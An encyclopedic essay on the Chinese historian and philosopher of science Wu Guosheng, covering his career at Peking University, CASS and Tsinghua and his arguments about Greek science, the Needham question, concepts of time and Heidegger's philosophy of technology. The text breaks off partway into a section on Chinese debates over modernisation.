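# Wu Guosheng: career, books and public role of a Chinese historian of science

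## Education and academic posts, from space physics to Tsinghua

Wu Guosheng (吴国盛, born 1964) is a Chinese historian and philosopher of science and the founding chair of the Department of the History of Science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies the history of Western scientific thought, the philosophy of science and technology, and how to present science to the public. General readers in China most likely know him for *The Journey of Science*, a history first published in 1995. His academic work is more contentious. He trained first as a scientist, but has spent much of his career arguing against scientism, the view that natural science is the only or the highest form of knowledge and should settle all questions.

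Wu's career also reflects a change in Chinese academic life. He entered the philosophy of science when it was still a branch of official Marxist philosophy, spent the 1990s in a state academy, and now works in a department devoted to the history of science as a subject of its own.

### Peking University, 1979–1986

Wu comes from Guangji, a county on the Yangtze in eastern Hubei that is now the city of Wuxue. Future Forum's *Jinsong, Wu Guosheng, and Wu Tong's Dialogue* (2016), the programme note for a public discussion, gives his date of birth as 5 September 1964. He entered Peking University at 15 to study space physics, according to *Prof. Wu Guosheng expounds “humanistic source of science”* (2016), a news item from the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. That age is consistent with a four-year course ending in July 1983, which would have begun in September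 1979, the month he turned 15.

Space physics deals with the ionosphere, the Earth's magnetic field and charged particles from the Sun. Wu studied it in the Department of Geophysics, and Peking University's staff profile *Wu Guosheng* (2020) lists his Bachelor of Science under that department. He was never a student of the physics department, so "physics graduate" describes him only loosely.

He then moved to the university's Department of Philosophy, where he completed a master's degree in dialectics of nature (自然辩证法) in July 1986. The name comes from unfinished notes in which Friedrich Engels tried to show that the natural sciences bear out general laws of dialectics, such as the passage of quantity into quality. In the People's Republic, it came to cover most of what a Western university would call philosophy of science, along with much of the history of science and the philosophy of technology.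 The discipline had its own research offices, journals and national society, and graduate students in the sciences took a course in it as part of their political education. Its scholars therefore taught a Marxist doctrine about nature while also trying to make sense of what scientists were finding, and these two jobs were not always compatible. University departments now mostly use the name "philosophy of science and technology", though the national society has kept the old one.

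Parts of the field were very young when Wu joined it. In *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据*, a survey of the philosophy of technology in China, Liu traces the subject over seventy years but counts it as an organised discipline for only about forty. The earlier years comprised a prehistory and a period when scholars mainly translated foreign theory.

The best first-hand account of these years is Wu (2012), *再读库恩* ("Kuhn Revisited"), an essay marking fifty years since the American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the book that made "paradigm" a common word. Wu remembers the 1980s as an exciting time, when philosophers of science brought in a great deal of Western work and their field became almost an outpost of the wider movement for freer thought. A Chinese translation of *Structure* came out in 1980. Kuhn's essay collection *The Essential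 Tension* followed in November 1981, and a month later the second national conference on the philosophy of science took Kuhn as its theme. Wu read both books as a graduate student.

Wu doubts, however, that Kuhn was a revolutionary in China in the way he had been in Britain and America. In those countries, Kuhn had attacked logical empiricism, a school that explained science through logic and observation and had dominated the field for decades. Chinese philosophers had no such tradition, and Wu thinks Kuhn's work was, for them, one of many new ideas that arrived once the country opened up.

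What they did have was an official philosophy, and they turned natural science against it. Wu gives three examples, from a line of work in which he took part himself:

- Official philosophers taught that the universe is infinite. Their critics answered with modern cosmology.
- They taught that matter is infinitely divisible. Here the critics used particle physics.
- They also taught that philosophy should guide scientific research, and the critics replied with the philosophical views of distinguished scientists, who had often thought otherwise.

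A geophysics graduate was presumably well equipped for this kind of argument, although Wu does not make the point.

Why Wu left physics is harder to establish. The university profiles give no reason for the change and name no supervisor for his master's degree or his doctorate. His account in the Kuhn essay starts when he was already a philosophy student. He does explain why he later stopped treating physics as an authority over philosophy, which happened during his years at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

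### The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 1986–1999

According to Future Forum, Wu went straight from his master's degree to the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), where he joined the section for philosophy of science and technology. Peking University's profile lists nothing between the degree, in 1986, and a post that began in 1997.

CASS is China's national research academy for the humanities and social sciences. It is easy to confuse with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a separate body that covers natural science. Their English names differ by one word, CASS was a department of the older academy until 1977, and both use the same ranks. A newcomer with a master's degree normally starts near the bottom as an assistant research fellow, equivalent to a lecturer, and may then rise to associate research fellow. The top rank is research fellow (研究员),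 equivalent to a full professor. English pages often translate this title as "researcher", so readers may not realize how senior it is.

SUSTech reported that Wu became a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences at 33, "the youngest ever", through an unconventional promotion. That is the wrong academy. Peking University places him at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences from 1997 to 1999. The age fits those dates, since Wu turned 33 in September 1997. "Unconventional" probably translates 破格, the Chinese term for a promotion that waives the usual seniority requirements. The phrase "the youngest ever" does not appear in either university profile, and SUSTech's notice is weak evidence for it because it gets the academy wrong.

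According to Future Forum's note, Wu entered the institute in 1986 "to be a research fellow", which would have made him the equal of a full professor at 21. The note probably conflates his joining the institute in 1986 with his promotion to the senior rank in 1997.

The eleven years between were difficult for his field. The institute's dialectics of nature office had published a journal, *自然科学哲学问题* (Philosophical Problems of Natural Science), that did much to bring foreign philosophy of science to Chinese readers, but it closed permanently in 1990. Wu says that scholarship declined generally and that academic books were very hard to publish. Ji Shuli, who had helped translate both of Kuhn's books, planned a Chinese selection of Kuhn's writings but had not published it by the time Kuhn died in 1996. Wu still published at least one book a year from 1993 to 1996, which may have helped his case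 for early promotion.

The preface to the first of those books comes closest to explaining how he came to see the relation between science and philosophy. According to his summary in the Kuhn essay, the preface is partly a criticism of his own earlier work. Philosophers of the 1980s had demanded that philosophy learn from science, or that science reform philosophy. Wu granted that this had corrected an earlier injustice, since official philosophers had treated natural science badly. But he argued that the demand was still political and left philosophy subordinate, now to science. He thought philosophers now had to secure their subject's independence, as scientists had to defend theirs. He called this position "anti-scientistic", meaning that philosophy need not follow natural science.

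In 1993 Wu argued that philosophy should follow history rather than science. Most Western philosophers of science would have chosen logic, but Wu names two people who led him to history. One was R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher and historian whose *The Idea of Nature* Wu translated in the late 1980s. The other was Kuhn, who was a doctoral student in physics at Harvard in 1947 when the university's president asked him to help teach a course on the history of science. While preparing for it, Kuhn read Aristotle's *Physics* and could not understand how so able a thinker had written what looked like nonsense. He then saw that Aristotle's physics had a different subject matter from modern physics and made sense in its own terms. Wu retells this episode at length, without comparing it to his own move out of physics, and says he has always followed Kuhn's method of understanding science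 through cases from its history.

Wu's essay is good evidence of what he was working on in the 1980s and early 1990s, but weaker evidence of what motivated him at the time. He wrote it for an anniversary, nearly twenty years after the preface, and was openly grateful to Kuhn. He states Collingwood's influence as a fact, but says he recognised Kuhn's on rereading.

Wu received his doctorate late, after he had become a full professor. Tsinghua University's undated profile, *Wu Guosheng*, dates the degree to July 1998, and Future Forum adds that it was in Western philosophy, from the academy's own graduate school. His dissertation dealt with technology and metaphysics. Becoming a professor first would be very odd in many countries, but it was less so in China, where universities began to award doctorates only in the early 1980s and scholars of Wu's age often took a post with a master's degree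 and wrote the dissertation while employed. His choice of subject is more telling than the timing, because he had trained in dialectics of nature but took his highest degree in the European tradition that he would draw on from then on.

### Peking University again, and Tsinghua

Wu returned to Peking University in 1999 as a professor in the Department of Philosophy and stayed until 2016. He also directed the university's Center for History and Philosophy of Science. To help fill the gap in translations left by the 1990s, he edited a series on the history and philosophy of science for the university's press. It included four of Kuhn's books: *The Copernican Revolution* and a new version of *Structure* in 2003, a revised *Essential Tension* in 2004, and *The Road since Structure* in 2012. Wu was one of the three translators of *The Copernican Revolution*. By his own count, only Kuhn's study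 of black-body theory was then missing.

He was a visiting scholar at the Harvard-Yenching Institute in the United States from September 2004 to June 2005, according to the institute's page *Wu Guosheng*. The institute, an independent foundation based at Harvard, hosts humanities and social science scholars from Asian universities for research visits. The page lists his field as philosophy and his interests as the history of early modern science and the phenomenology of science and technology. Phenomenology, the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, starts from how things appear in experience and use.

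The profiles give only the year of Wu's move to Tsinghua, but introductions at two public lectures place it between April and October 2016. Future Forum still introduced him as a Peking University professor on 17 April. When he spoke at SUSTech on 28 October, his hosts introduced him as a professor in Tsinghua's School of Humanities. He probably moved over the summer, between academic years. Tsinghua established its Department of the History of Science in 2017, with Wu as its first chair.

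Wu still headed Tsinghua University's Department of the History of Science in February 2025, according to the department's yearbook, *科学史系 2025 年年鉴* (2026). He spent the winter break translating *The Exact Sciences in Antiquity*, a book on Babylonian, Egyptian and Greek mathematics and astronomy by the Austrian-born historian Otto Neugebauer. In May he published an article on the origins of experimental science in Peking University's journal. That year he taught undergraduates a course on the Scientific Revolution and a general course on science, and graduate students a course on historiography, the study of how people write history. Five postdoctoral researchers he supervised finished their terms between October and December.

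### Awards and offices

Wu received two personal awards, both listed in Peking University's profile of him. In 1998, the year of his doctorate, he won the sixth Science and Technology Award for Chinese Youth, which mostly goes to young natural scientists and engineers. In 2002, the Ministry of Education selected him for its Excellent Young Teachers Program.

His offices in learned societies are harder to date because profiles list those he held at the time of writing but seldom give the dates he took them up. He was vice president of the Chinese Society for the History of Science and Technology at some time before April 2016, when Future Forum listed it as a past office. In April 2020 he was director of the same society's education committee. He also directed the committee on science communication and science education of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature, the national society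 for the discipline he had trained in.

Tsinghua University's page likewise lists him as chair of the education committee, but gives his post in the dialectics society as chair of the academic committee. The page is undated, though its list of books runs to 2018. He may have moved from one dialectics society post to the other or held both.

As of April 2020, Wu was a member of the discipline appraisal group for the history of science and technology, under the Academic Degrees Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet. These groups advise the government on which universities may award graduate degrees in a subject.

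## What science is, and whether ancient China had it

Wu wrote *The Journey of Science* (科学的历程, 1995) for readers with no training in the subject. It covers the period from the earliest civilisations to the twentieth century. In 1996 the Communist Party's Publicity Department gave it a "Five Ones" award, the department's prize for exemplary cultural works. The book also won a Beijing Science and Technology Award in 2009.

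At Tsinghua, Wu and his colleague Hu Yilin teach a year-long undergraduate course on five thousand years of science and technology. The course mainly follows Western history, with Chinese history as a contrast, and concentrates on the origin of science in Greece, the Scientific Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. In his book *What Is Science* (什么是科学), Wu explains why China serves only as a contrast. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, dates the book to 2016.

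### Three kinds of science

Wu thinks that Chinese people commonly misunderstand what science is. Many count the compass, papermaking, gunpowder and printing as scientific achievements, although all four are techniques, and everyday Chinese combines science and technology in one word, *keji* (科技). According to SUSTech, Wu's October 2016 lecture in Shenzhen covered the origin of the modern Chinese concept of science and argued that science is essentially one of the humanities. He means that the Greeks had an ideal of the free person and thought people became free partly by pursuing knowledge for its own sake.

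Wu calls what the Greeks produced "rational science", and geometry is the clearest case. A surveyor wants to know the area of a field, whereas Euclid wanted to prove, from a few definitions and postulates, why a figure must have the area it has. Modern mathematical and experimental science inherited this respect for proof, but on Wu's account its aim is power over nature.

The book also treats natural history as a kind of science in its own right. Natural historians describe and classify particular things, such as plants, animals, minerals and places, without trying to deduce them from principles.

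By these definitions, ancient China had neither Greek rational science nor modern experimental science, but it had a good deal of natural history. Wu thinks Chinese learning about nature is better understood as natural history than as a failed attempt at physics. Liu Huajie, a philosopher at Peking University, goes further in *论博物学的复兴与未来生态文明* (2017), an essay on reviving natural history. He argues that every region has its own natural history, and that people lived by it and by traditional crafts for 99.9% of the human past.

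### From Greek learning to modern science

Wu sets out the historical side of the argument in *没有基督教就没有近代科学* ("No Christianity, No Modern Science"), an article from his last years at Peking University. He opens by claiming that the Chinese missed Greek rational science because they lacked a free spirit of scholarship for its own sake, and that they cannot properly understand modern science because they misunderstand Christianity.

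In Wu's account, Greek science lay dormant in Byzantium after Rome. Scholars in the Islamic world translated it and added to it for about four hundred years, but it did not last there. Latin Europe received it late, in twelfth-century translations, and absorbed it slowly. Wu thinks the slowness helped, because it gave Europeans time to build an institution and a body of thought that could sustain it.

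The institution was the university. *Universitas* originally meant any guild, and a university was a guild of students or teachers with legal standing. At Bologna, students hired the professors and fined them for bad teaching, and professors had to deposit money in advance to cover the fines. Universities could defend themselves because authority in medieval Europe was divided. They could use a papal charter against the town and the emperor's support against the Church. Chinese cities, by contrast, belonged to the emperor, and Wu sees nothing in them like Europe's self-governing towns and guilds.

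Wu also stresses what the universities taught. Students studied the liberal arts before going on to law, medicine or theology. Universities taught almost none of the "mechanical arts", such as building and metalwork. At some of the formal disputations used in teaching, the audience could raise any question, even one damaging to theology, but the master was expected to reach a safe conclusion. Wu compares this with a saying in today's China that research is free but publicity has its discipline.

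The body of thought was scholasticism, which tried to defend Christian doctrine by rational argument. Early Christian writers had treated philosophy as subordinate to theology. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas made the two independent disciplines, which Wu believes greatly raised the status of reason. Some church authorities resisted the growing role of philosophy. They banned Aristotle's natural philosophy at Paris in 1210, and the city's bishop condemned 219 propositions in 1277.

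Wu does not think this was enough to produce modern science. He credits the nominalists with breaking up a thoroughly rational Aristotelianism that had become an obstacle to it. The nominalists were scholastic philosophers who held that only individual things are real and that universals, such as "redness", are just names. They also insisted that God is all-powerful and that no law of reason binds him.

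The debate over empty space shows how this worked. Aristotle had argued that a void is impossible:

- A place is whatever surrounds a body, so a place with nothing in it is a contradiction.
- Bodies move naturally because places differ, and a void has no such differences.
- Speed depends on the balance between force and resistance. With no resistance, a body would move infinitely fast.

The nominalists replied that if God created the world, there was presumably a void before it, and if he could make a void outside the world, he could make one inside it. Philosophers could now think about motion in ways that Aristotle had ruled out. Around the same time, scholars at Merton College, Oxford, worked out that in a given time, a steadily accelerating body covers the same distance as one moving at a constant speed equal to the average of the first body's initial and final speeds, or d = ½(v₀ + v₁)t.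 Galileo later needed this result for falling bodies.

In the last step, Wu follows the American political philosopher Michael Gillespie. A God not bound by reason was frightening, because nature then had no reliable order and nobody could earn salvation. Modern Europeans responded by claiming for themselves the freedom and creative will that the nominalists had given to God, and set out to impose order on nature by mastering it. Wu thinks this is why modern science is so unlike Greek science, even though it descends from it.

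This account's history of translation and universities is well established. The claim in the title is much harder to support, because modern science arose only in Europe, and one case cannot show which of its features were necessary. Wu mainly tests the claim against the Islamic world. Relying on the historian Edward Grant, he says Greek science never took root there, partly because Islam spread quickly by conquest and had less need to come to terms with pagan learning. But astronomers at Maragha and Damascus were still devising new planetary models in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, after the golden age Wu describes had ended. His argument that a frightening God led to the conquest of nature is weaker still, because he names no seventeenth-century scientist who took up experiments for that reason.

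The main gap in Wu's earlier argument is experiment. Wu himself says that the scholastics put their talent into logical deduction rather than experimental tests, and that modern science came from a revolution and was not merely an extension of scholasticism. His May 2025 article, *论实验科学的起源* ("On the Origin of Experimental Science"), addresses experiment directly. It would extend the earlier argument if it traces experiment to the same theology, but would revise it if it gives more weight to, say, craftsmen's workshops or alchemy, which hardly appear in the earlier article.

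### The Needham question

Wu's argument bears on the best-known problem in the field, the Needham question, named after Joseph Needham, the British biochemist who began the multi-volume *Science and Civilisation in China* in 1954. *關於中國近代科學落後原因的討論* (1997), a survey in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, gives the 1964 version of the question: why did modern science develop only in Europe, and not in China or India, and why was China so much better than the West at applying natural knowledge to practical needs from the first century BC to the fifteenth century AD?

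Chinese writers had asked the first part of Needham's question long before he did. Ren Hongjun, who founded the journal *Science* in 1915, blamed the lack of an inductive method. Five years later Liang Qichao, a leading reformer, blamed an old habit of ranking virtue above skill.

Wu's distinctions suggest that China was good at applying knowledge because it valued useful knowledge, and that it did not produce modern science because it had no tradition of useless knowledge to start from. If modern science needed both Greek philosophy and Christian theology, its appearance in China would have been far more surprising than its absence.

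Part of this answer does not depend on Wu's definitions. Toby Huff, an American sociologist, argued in 1993 that Europe's legal corporations gave universities the autonomy to debate freely, while Chinese scholars depended on the imperial bureaucracy. Miao Wei summarises Huff's argument in *关于"李约瑟问题"，我看了三本书* (2026), a magazine column on three books about the question. Huff's view is close to Wu's account of the university, and a reader could accept it and still believe that ancient China had plenty of science.

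Three historians make the best case against Wu's conclusion, though none of them was answering him. Dong Guangbi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *中国科学传统及其世界意义* (2015), a defence of the Chinese scientific tradition, a year before Wu's book. He accepts that science in the strict sense, a system combining logic, mathematics and experiment, was born in modern Europe. But he thinks the same standard would exclude the Greeks. Until the end of the fifteenth century, he says, East and West were working on similar problems and neither had grasped the modern method. He concludes that if historians can speak of "ancient Greek science", they can speak of ancient Chinese science too.

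Dong then describes a tradition with its own standards. By the end of the Han dynasty, in AD 220, Chinese scholars had model works in mathematics, astronomy, geography, agriculture and medicine, and their successors built on them for centuries. In the fifth century, Zu Chongzhi placed π between 3.1415926 and 3.1415927, a result nobody improved on until 1427. Dong also thinks that China began to modernise its own science three times, and that the Jurchen conquest of the Song capital in 1127, the Manchu conquest of 1644 and the Opium War cut these attempts short.

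The evidence for a cumulative tradition seems strong to us now, even in Dong's brief account, but he is less convincing about what the tradition led to. He writes that it made an indelible contribution to the birth of modern science, and later that it made no important contribution. He also suggests that recent science is moving towards Chinese ways of thinking, citing quantum field theory's description of particles as coming into being and vanishing. The resemblance is loose, and physicists did not arrive at the theory through Chinese philosophy.

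Geoffrey Lloyd, a Cambridge historian of Greek science and former chair of the trust that runs the Needham Research Institute, objects to asking whether ancient China had science. In *After Joseph Needham* (2019), which began as a 2016 lecture, he criticises Needham for sorting Chinese work into modern Western subjects, such as physics and engineering, and judging it by how close it came to seventeenth-century European science. No one in ancient China, or in Europe before the nineteenth century, thought of themselves as a scientist. Lloyd thinks historians should ask what these people thought they were doing.

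He adds that nobody can say what China lacked without first saying what the scientific method is, and he doubts that there is only one, since astronomers cannot experiment on distant galaxies. In his view, controlled experiments grew out of ordinary trial and error, and deductive proof is a tidier version of ordinary argument. A search for the single origin of science is therefore likely to mislead. He concludes that the Needham question has no answer, because more than fifty years have passed without anything near a consensus.

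This is a serious problem for Wu's search for the one place where science began, but a less serious one for his division of science into kinds. Lloyd himself wants historians to recognise that inquiry takes many forms.

Benjamin Elman, a historian of China at Princeton, is more concerned with how the contrast arose. Elman (2003), in *Rethinking the Twentieth Century Denigration of Traditional Chinese Science and Medicine*, describes a "failure narrative" that developed alongside similar accounts of why China had no democracy or capitalism. Late Qing scholars had discussed Western science under the term *gezhi* (格致), an old Confucian name for the investigation of things, which left room for native learning. Around 1900 the Japanese word for science, *kagaku* (科学 in Chinese), replaced it, and "modern science" came to mean Western science only. Reformers and revolutionaries then disparaged traditional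 studies of nature to clear the way for new institutions. Elman also criticises "self-serving appeals to Greek deductive logic" in accounts of the West's success.

Elman is equally critical of the Qing scholars who claimed that Western science came from ancient China, and says they relied on forced parallels. In *Some Comparative Issues in the World History of Science and Technology*, he concedes that the focus on China's "failure" is heuristically interesting. He and Wu both start from the history of the Chinese word for science, but Wu thinks the Chinese adopted science without its Greek purpose, while Elman thinks the new word hid much of what Chinese scholars had known.

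### Astronomy as a test

Astronomy is a good case for judging how much of this disagreement is about the word "science" and how much is about what happened, because the two sides accept most of the same facts about it.

Imperial China had two studies of the heavens. *Tianwen* (天文), the "patterns of heaven", covered unusual events and what they might mean for the state. *Lifa* (历法) was the mathematical work of making calendars and predicting eclipses. Lloyd warns against translating them as "astrology" and "astronomy". *Tianwen* was about more than prediction, and *lifa* did not include geometrical models of planetary motion, which were central to Greek astronomy. The state eventually employed many astronomers and set their agenda.

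Dong counts more than 100 observations of sunspots, 600 of comets and 1,000 of solar eclipses in Chinese records. In 1054 Chinese observers noted a "guest star" that later astronomers identified as the supernova that left the Crab Nebula.

Everyone in this debate can accept all of that. Dong calls Chinese astronomy science because it was systematic and cumulative. Wu can call the records natural history and say that they lack the explanations a Greek would have wanted. Whether Chinese astronomy was "science" is therefore mostly a question of definition, and new evidence about eclipses would not settle it.

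Wu's definitions seem too narrow, though, at least for the study of the heavens, because they have no obvious place for *lifa* or Babylonian astronomy. *Lifa* was mathematical prediction, so it fits natural history poorly, and it did not work by geometrical proof, so it is not Greek rational science either. The same is true of Babylonian astronomy, which Lloyd counts as a major breakthrough because it found regularities that made the planets predictable.

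Wu also makes a factual claim about motive, that the Greeks inquired freely and for its own sake and the Chinese did not. Lloyd's evidence supports the claim that the Greeks were free, but not that they pursued knowledge for its own sake. Greek astronomers had no state posts and could choose their own problems. But they had to earn a living, most often by casting horoscopes, and otherwise by teaching and giving public lectures to attract paying students. Lloyd thinks this competition partly explains their startling ideas, including a moving Earth.

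China also had exceptions. In about 565, after more than thirty years of observation, Zhang Zixin discovered that the Sun and planets appear to move at uneven speeds. According to the *Book of Sui*, the official history of the period, he did this work on an island where he had taken refuge from a rebellion. He held no post in the calendar office at the time.

Mathematics raises the same issue. The *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, the Han dynasty's model work, has 246 problems on matters such as field areas, grain exchange and taxes, and is very unlike Euclid's *Elements*. But Liu Hui's commentary of 263 explains why many of its methods are correct, which people did not need to know to use them. Ji Yang's *墨家的偏去法实验科学理论探赜* makes the bolder claim that the writings of the Mohists, a philosophical school of the Warring States period, contain a theory of controlled experiment. This claim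 depends on a new reading of very difficult texts, which other scholars would have to accept before it could be used as evidence against Wu's view.

A few such cases do not overturn the contrast between the two societies. China had nothing like the medieval university, and no Chinese work had the influence there that Euclid's Elements had in Europe. But the cases do suggest that the societies differed more in their institutions than in whether their people loved knowledge.

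## Time, technology and human beings

Wu published *Greek Spatial Concepts* (希腊空间概念) in 1994 and *Ideas of Time* (时间的观念) in 1996, two decades before *What Is Science*. Each book traces the history of one concept. They belong to the intellectual history of science, which studies changes in concepts such as space, time and nature rather than inventions or institutions. A new edition of *Ideas of Time* appeared in 2006, and according to Peking University, the book won first prize in Beijing's awards for philosophy and social science in 2008.

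### Space and time as concepts with a history

Aristotle's arguments against the void show that he thought places differed in kind, which was how he explained why stones fall and fire rises. Modern readers tend to picture space as an empty container, the same in every direction, and to assume that the Greeks had a cruder version of this picture. Newton's first law makes little sense in Aristotle's world. It says that a body left to itself keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, so it needs a space without special places, in which a straight line can go on forever. Wu still works on this change in the concept of space. In November 2025 he spoke on what the first law meant for the history of ideas at the annual meeting of the Chinese Society for the History of Science and Technology, according to Tsinghua University's yearbook.

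The concept of time changed in a similar way. Aristotle defined time as the number of motion with respect to before and after, so without change there would be no time to count. Newton separated time from motion. In a passage that Li Qingzhou (2019) quotes in *清漏声长*, an essay on the physics of timekeeping, Newton says that absolute time flows evenly by its own nature, without relation to anything outside it, and that hours, days and years are only measures of it taken from visible motion. Every clock might therefore be wrong, even the turning heavens, whereas Aristotle could only compare one motion with another.

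Comparisons with China usually start from the word *shi* (时), which first meant a season and later also the right moment for doing something, such as sowing. The French sinologists Marcel Granet and François Jullien both argued that classical Chinese thinkers thought in terms of seasons and occasions, and did not conceive of time as a uniform line independent of events. This may be true of the philosophers, but it does not describe the calendar-makers well. They numbered days in a repeating sixty-day cycle that continued regardless of season or reign. At the end of the first century BC, the astronomer Liu Xin counted 143,127 years back from his own era to the starting point of his system. A contrast between "Chinese time" and "Western time" therefore depends a good deal on which writers one reads.

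The profiles that list Wu's two books do not describe their arguments, so his recent remarks are a better guide to how he thinks about timekeeping. In February 2025 he presented his translation of Neugebauer's *The Exact Sciences in Antiquity* to his department. Summarising the book, he said that Western mathematical astronomy kept to one ancient pattern until Newton, in which astronomers mainly made tables for fixing the calendar, which people needed for festivals and divination. He added that the Metonic cycle, which he described as common to the ancient world, came from Babylon. The cycle matches 19 solar years to 235 lunar months, which differ by only about two hours, so a calendar-maker can keep the months in step with the seasons by adding seven extra months every 19 years. Chinese calendar-makers used the same rule.

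In the discussion Wu defended his Chinese title for the book, *古代的精密科学*. He said that the first character of *jingmi* (精密, "exact") stands for the Greek pursuit of certainty, and the second for the Chinese pursuit of practical use. The remark was light, but it drew the same contrast that organises *What Is Science*, and Babylon again has no clear place in that contrast.

### What a mechanical clock changes

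Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, made the best-known case that a device can alter the idea it was built to serve. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934) he called the clock, not the steam engine, the key machine of the industrial age. The clock's effect on the idea of time is easiest to see in the length of an hour.

For most purposes, people in Roman and early medieval Europe divided the daylight into twelve hours, whatever the season. At Beijing's latitude the Sun is up for about 15 hours at midsummer and 9 hours 20 minutes at midwinter, so such an hour would last about 75 minutes in June and 47 in December. Each hour was a share of the daylight, and someone who asked the time was asking how much of it had gone.

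Weight-driven clocks spread through European towns from about 1300. A falling weight turns a wheel, and a mechanism called an escapement stops and releases the wheel at nearly regular intervals. The clock counts these beats, so its natural unit is an equal hour, and anyone who wanted the old unequal hours would have to keep adjusting the machine. As towns adopted equal hours, people stopped counting the hours from sunrise and began giving sunrise itself a clock time, about a quarter to five in June and half past seven in December. Employers could now buy labour by the hour, and Newton's evenly flowing time may have seemed more like common sense to people who lived by such clocks.

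The next change, described in Bastian's *Time*, came around 1900, when people stopped setting clocks by local noon and adopted standard hours at a fixed offset from Greenwich, which caused some agitation. In China today, the state and the network set one official time for the whole country, so in Kashgar, in the far west, the Sun is highest at nearly three in the afternoon.

This history is weaker evidence for the power of the machine than it looks, because the mechanical clock made equal hours convenient but towns, employers and governments had to make them compulsory. Long before Europe had mechanical clocks, Chinese officials divided the day and night into twelve equal double-hours, which they measured with water clocks. Alongside these they kept night watches whose length changed with the season. Japan is an even better test, because Europeans brought mechanical clocks there in the sixteenth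 century and Japanese craftsmen redesigned them, with movable weights and adjustable dials, to show unequal hours. Japan kept those hours until the government changed the system in 1873.

### From the history of science to Heidegger

The subtitle of *Thoughts Rooted in History* (由史入思, 2018) describes Wu's path from the intellectual history of science to a phenomenological philosophy of science and technology. His 1998 doctoral dissertation, "Technology and Metaphysics", was an early step and won a national award for outstanding dissertations in 2001. He published *Worried Thinking about Modernization* (现代化之忧思) in 1999 and *Lectures on the Philosophy of Technology* (技术哲学讲演录) in 2009.

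The dissertation's title joins two topics that Heidegger had already linked. Heidegger thought that modern technology completes Western metaphysics, because both treat whatever exists as something a subject can represent and control. He made this argument most fully in his 1953 lecture "The Question Concerning Technology".

Heidegger begins with the ordinary view that technology is a human activity and a means to human ends. He accepts that this is correct, even for a power station, but thinks it leaves out something more basic, which is how things have to appear to people before they can use them this way. His first example is a silversmith making a chalice. The smith works with the silver, the shape of a chalice and the rite it is for, and helps the object come into being. The Greeks called this kind of skill *technê*. *The Question Concerning Technê*, an essay by the American philosopher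 Andrew Feenberg, stresses that Heidegger contrasts *technê* with modern technology throughout.

Heidegger's example of modern technology is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant makes the river a supplier of water pressure for turbines that feed a grid, whereas an old wooden bridge joins the two banks and leaves the river as it was. He adds that even the Rhine's scenery is treated as a supply, since the holiday industry has put it on order for tour groups. As the philosopher Yuk Hui summarizes it in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (Urbanomic, 2016), Heidegger calls this state of affairs "enframing" (*Gestell*), in which every being is reduced to "standing-reserve", or stock that people can measure, calculate and exploit. Heidegger thinks people end up seeing themselves as stock too, and he mentions the phrase "human resources".

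He fears that people will forget that things can appear in any other way. He does not think using machines more wisely would prevent this, because the desire to manage technology well is part of the same outlook.

Heidegger also argues in the lecture that modern physicists treated nature from the start as a system of forces that can be calculated in advance, and so already had the outlook that machines would later embody. He therefore rejects the view that technology is applied science, even though modern physics is older than modern machine technology by well over a century. Wu makes a very similar claim, that modern science aims at power over nature and Greek science did not. In his account, the Greeks are both the origin of science and evidence that people once studied nature without wanting to master it.

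The weakness of both arguments is that they assume the Greeks were as disinterested as Wu and Heidegger say. Some Greek astronomers made their living by casting horoscopes, so they were putting their knowledge of the heavens to practical use.

### Whether technology is a neutral tool

On the instrumental view, technology is a means, and people should judge it by how they use it. A knife, for example, can cut bread or kill someone. The view has the advantages of keeping responsibility with the people who act and letting a government approve one use of nuclear physics while forbidding another.

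In his preface to the Chinese philosopher Liu Zheng's book on Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the ethics of technology, Wu counts the ethical problems of high technology among the most important philosophical problems of the age. He rejects traditional ethics of technology as incomplete because it connects ethics and technology only through the consequences of technology, and so misses a deeper, internal link.

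Most of the preface explains how Liu Zheng finds this link in the human body. Merleau-Ponty, a French phenomenologist, held that people know the world first through bodily skill and only later through theory. A blind man who is used to his cane feels the pavement at the cane's tip, rather than feeling the cane and inferring the pavement from it. Perception also has standards built into it. A gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until it looks right, without a rule for the distance.

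Liu Zheng takes this sense of right and wrong fit as the source of ethics and the body's skill as the source of technology, so the two share an origin. To explain how they diverge, he uses Merleau-Ponty's idea of reversibility, that when one hand touches the other, each can be the one touching or the one touched.

If this is correct, skill with tools has been part of being human from the beginning, and a new technology can change what people notice and care about before they decide how to use it. Wu does not say this explicitly, but it follows from the view he praises and explains why he thinks counting consequences is not enough.

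He made a comparable point about numbers in his talk on Neugebauer. The Greeks wrote numerals with letters of the alphabet, and Wu said that this held back their arithmetic and shows that language carries being and knowledge. A notation is a tool, and on this account it helped determine what its users could think. But the Greek astronomer Ptolemy calculated with base-60 fractions borrowed from Babylon, which suggests that people can notice the limits of a tool and look for a better one.

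The step from skill to ethics is the hardest part of Liu Zheng's argument to accept. A gallery visitor who stands too close to a painting has made no moral mistake, and a torturer may handle his instruments with perfect bodily ease. Skill alone therefore doesn't explain why some of the norms people feel are moral ones. An instrumentalist can also accept most of what Merleau-Ponty says about canes and still judge technologies by their results, as long as those results include changes in perception and habit.

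### Worrying about modernisation in a country that wanted it

*Worried Thinking about Modernization* appeared when many Chinese intellectuals were changing their minds about modernisation. Tao Dongfeng described the change that same year in *從呼喚現代化到反思現代性* (1999) ("From Calling for Modernisation to Reflecting on Modernity"), an article in *Twenty-First Century*. In the 1980s, he writes, Chinese intellectuals believed that the only modernity was that of the capitalist West and that traditional culture was the main obstacle to it. They attacked tradition and the radical left of the Mao years together, since both seemed the opposite of modern. In the 1990s scholars began to examine the theory of modernisation itself.

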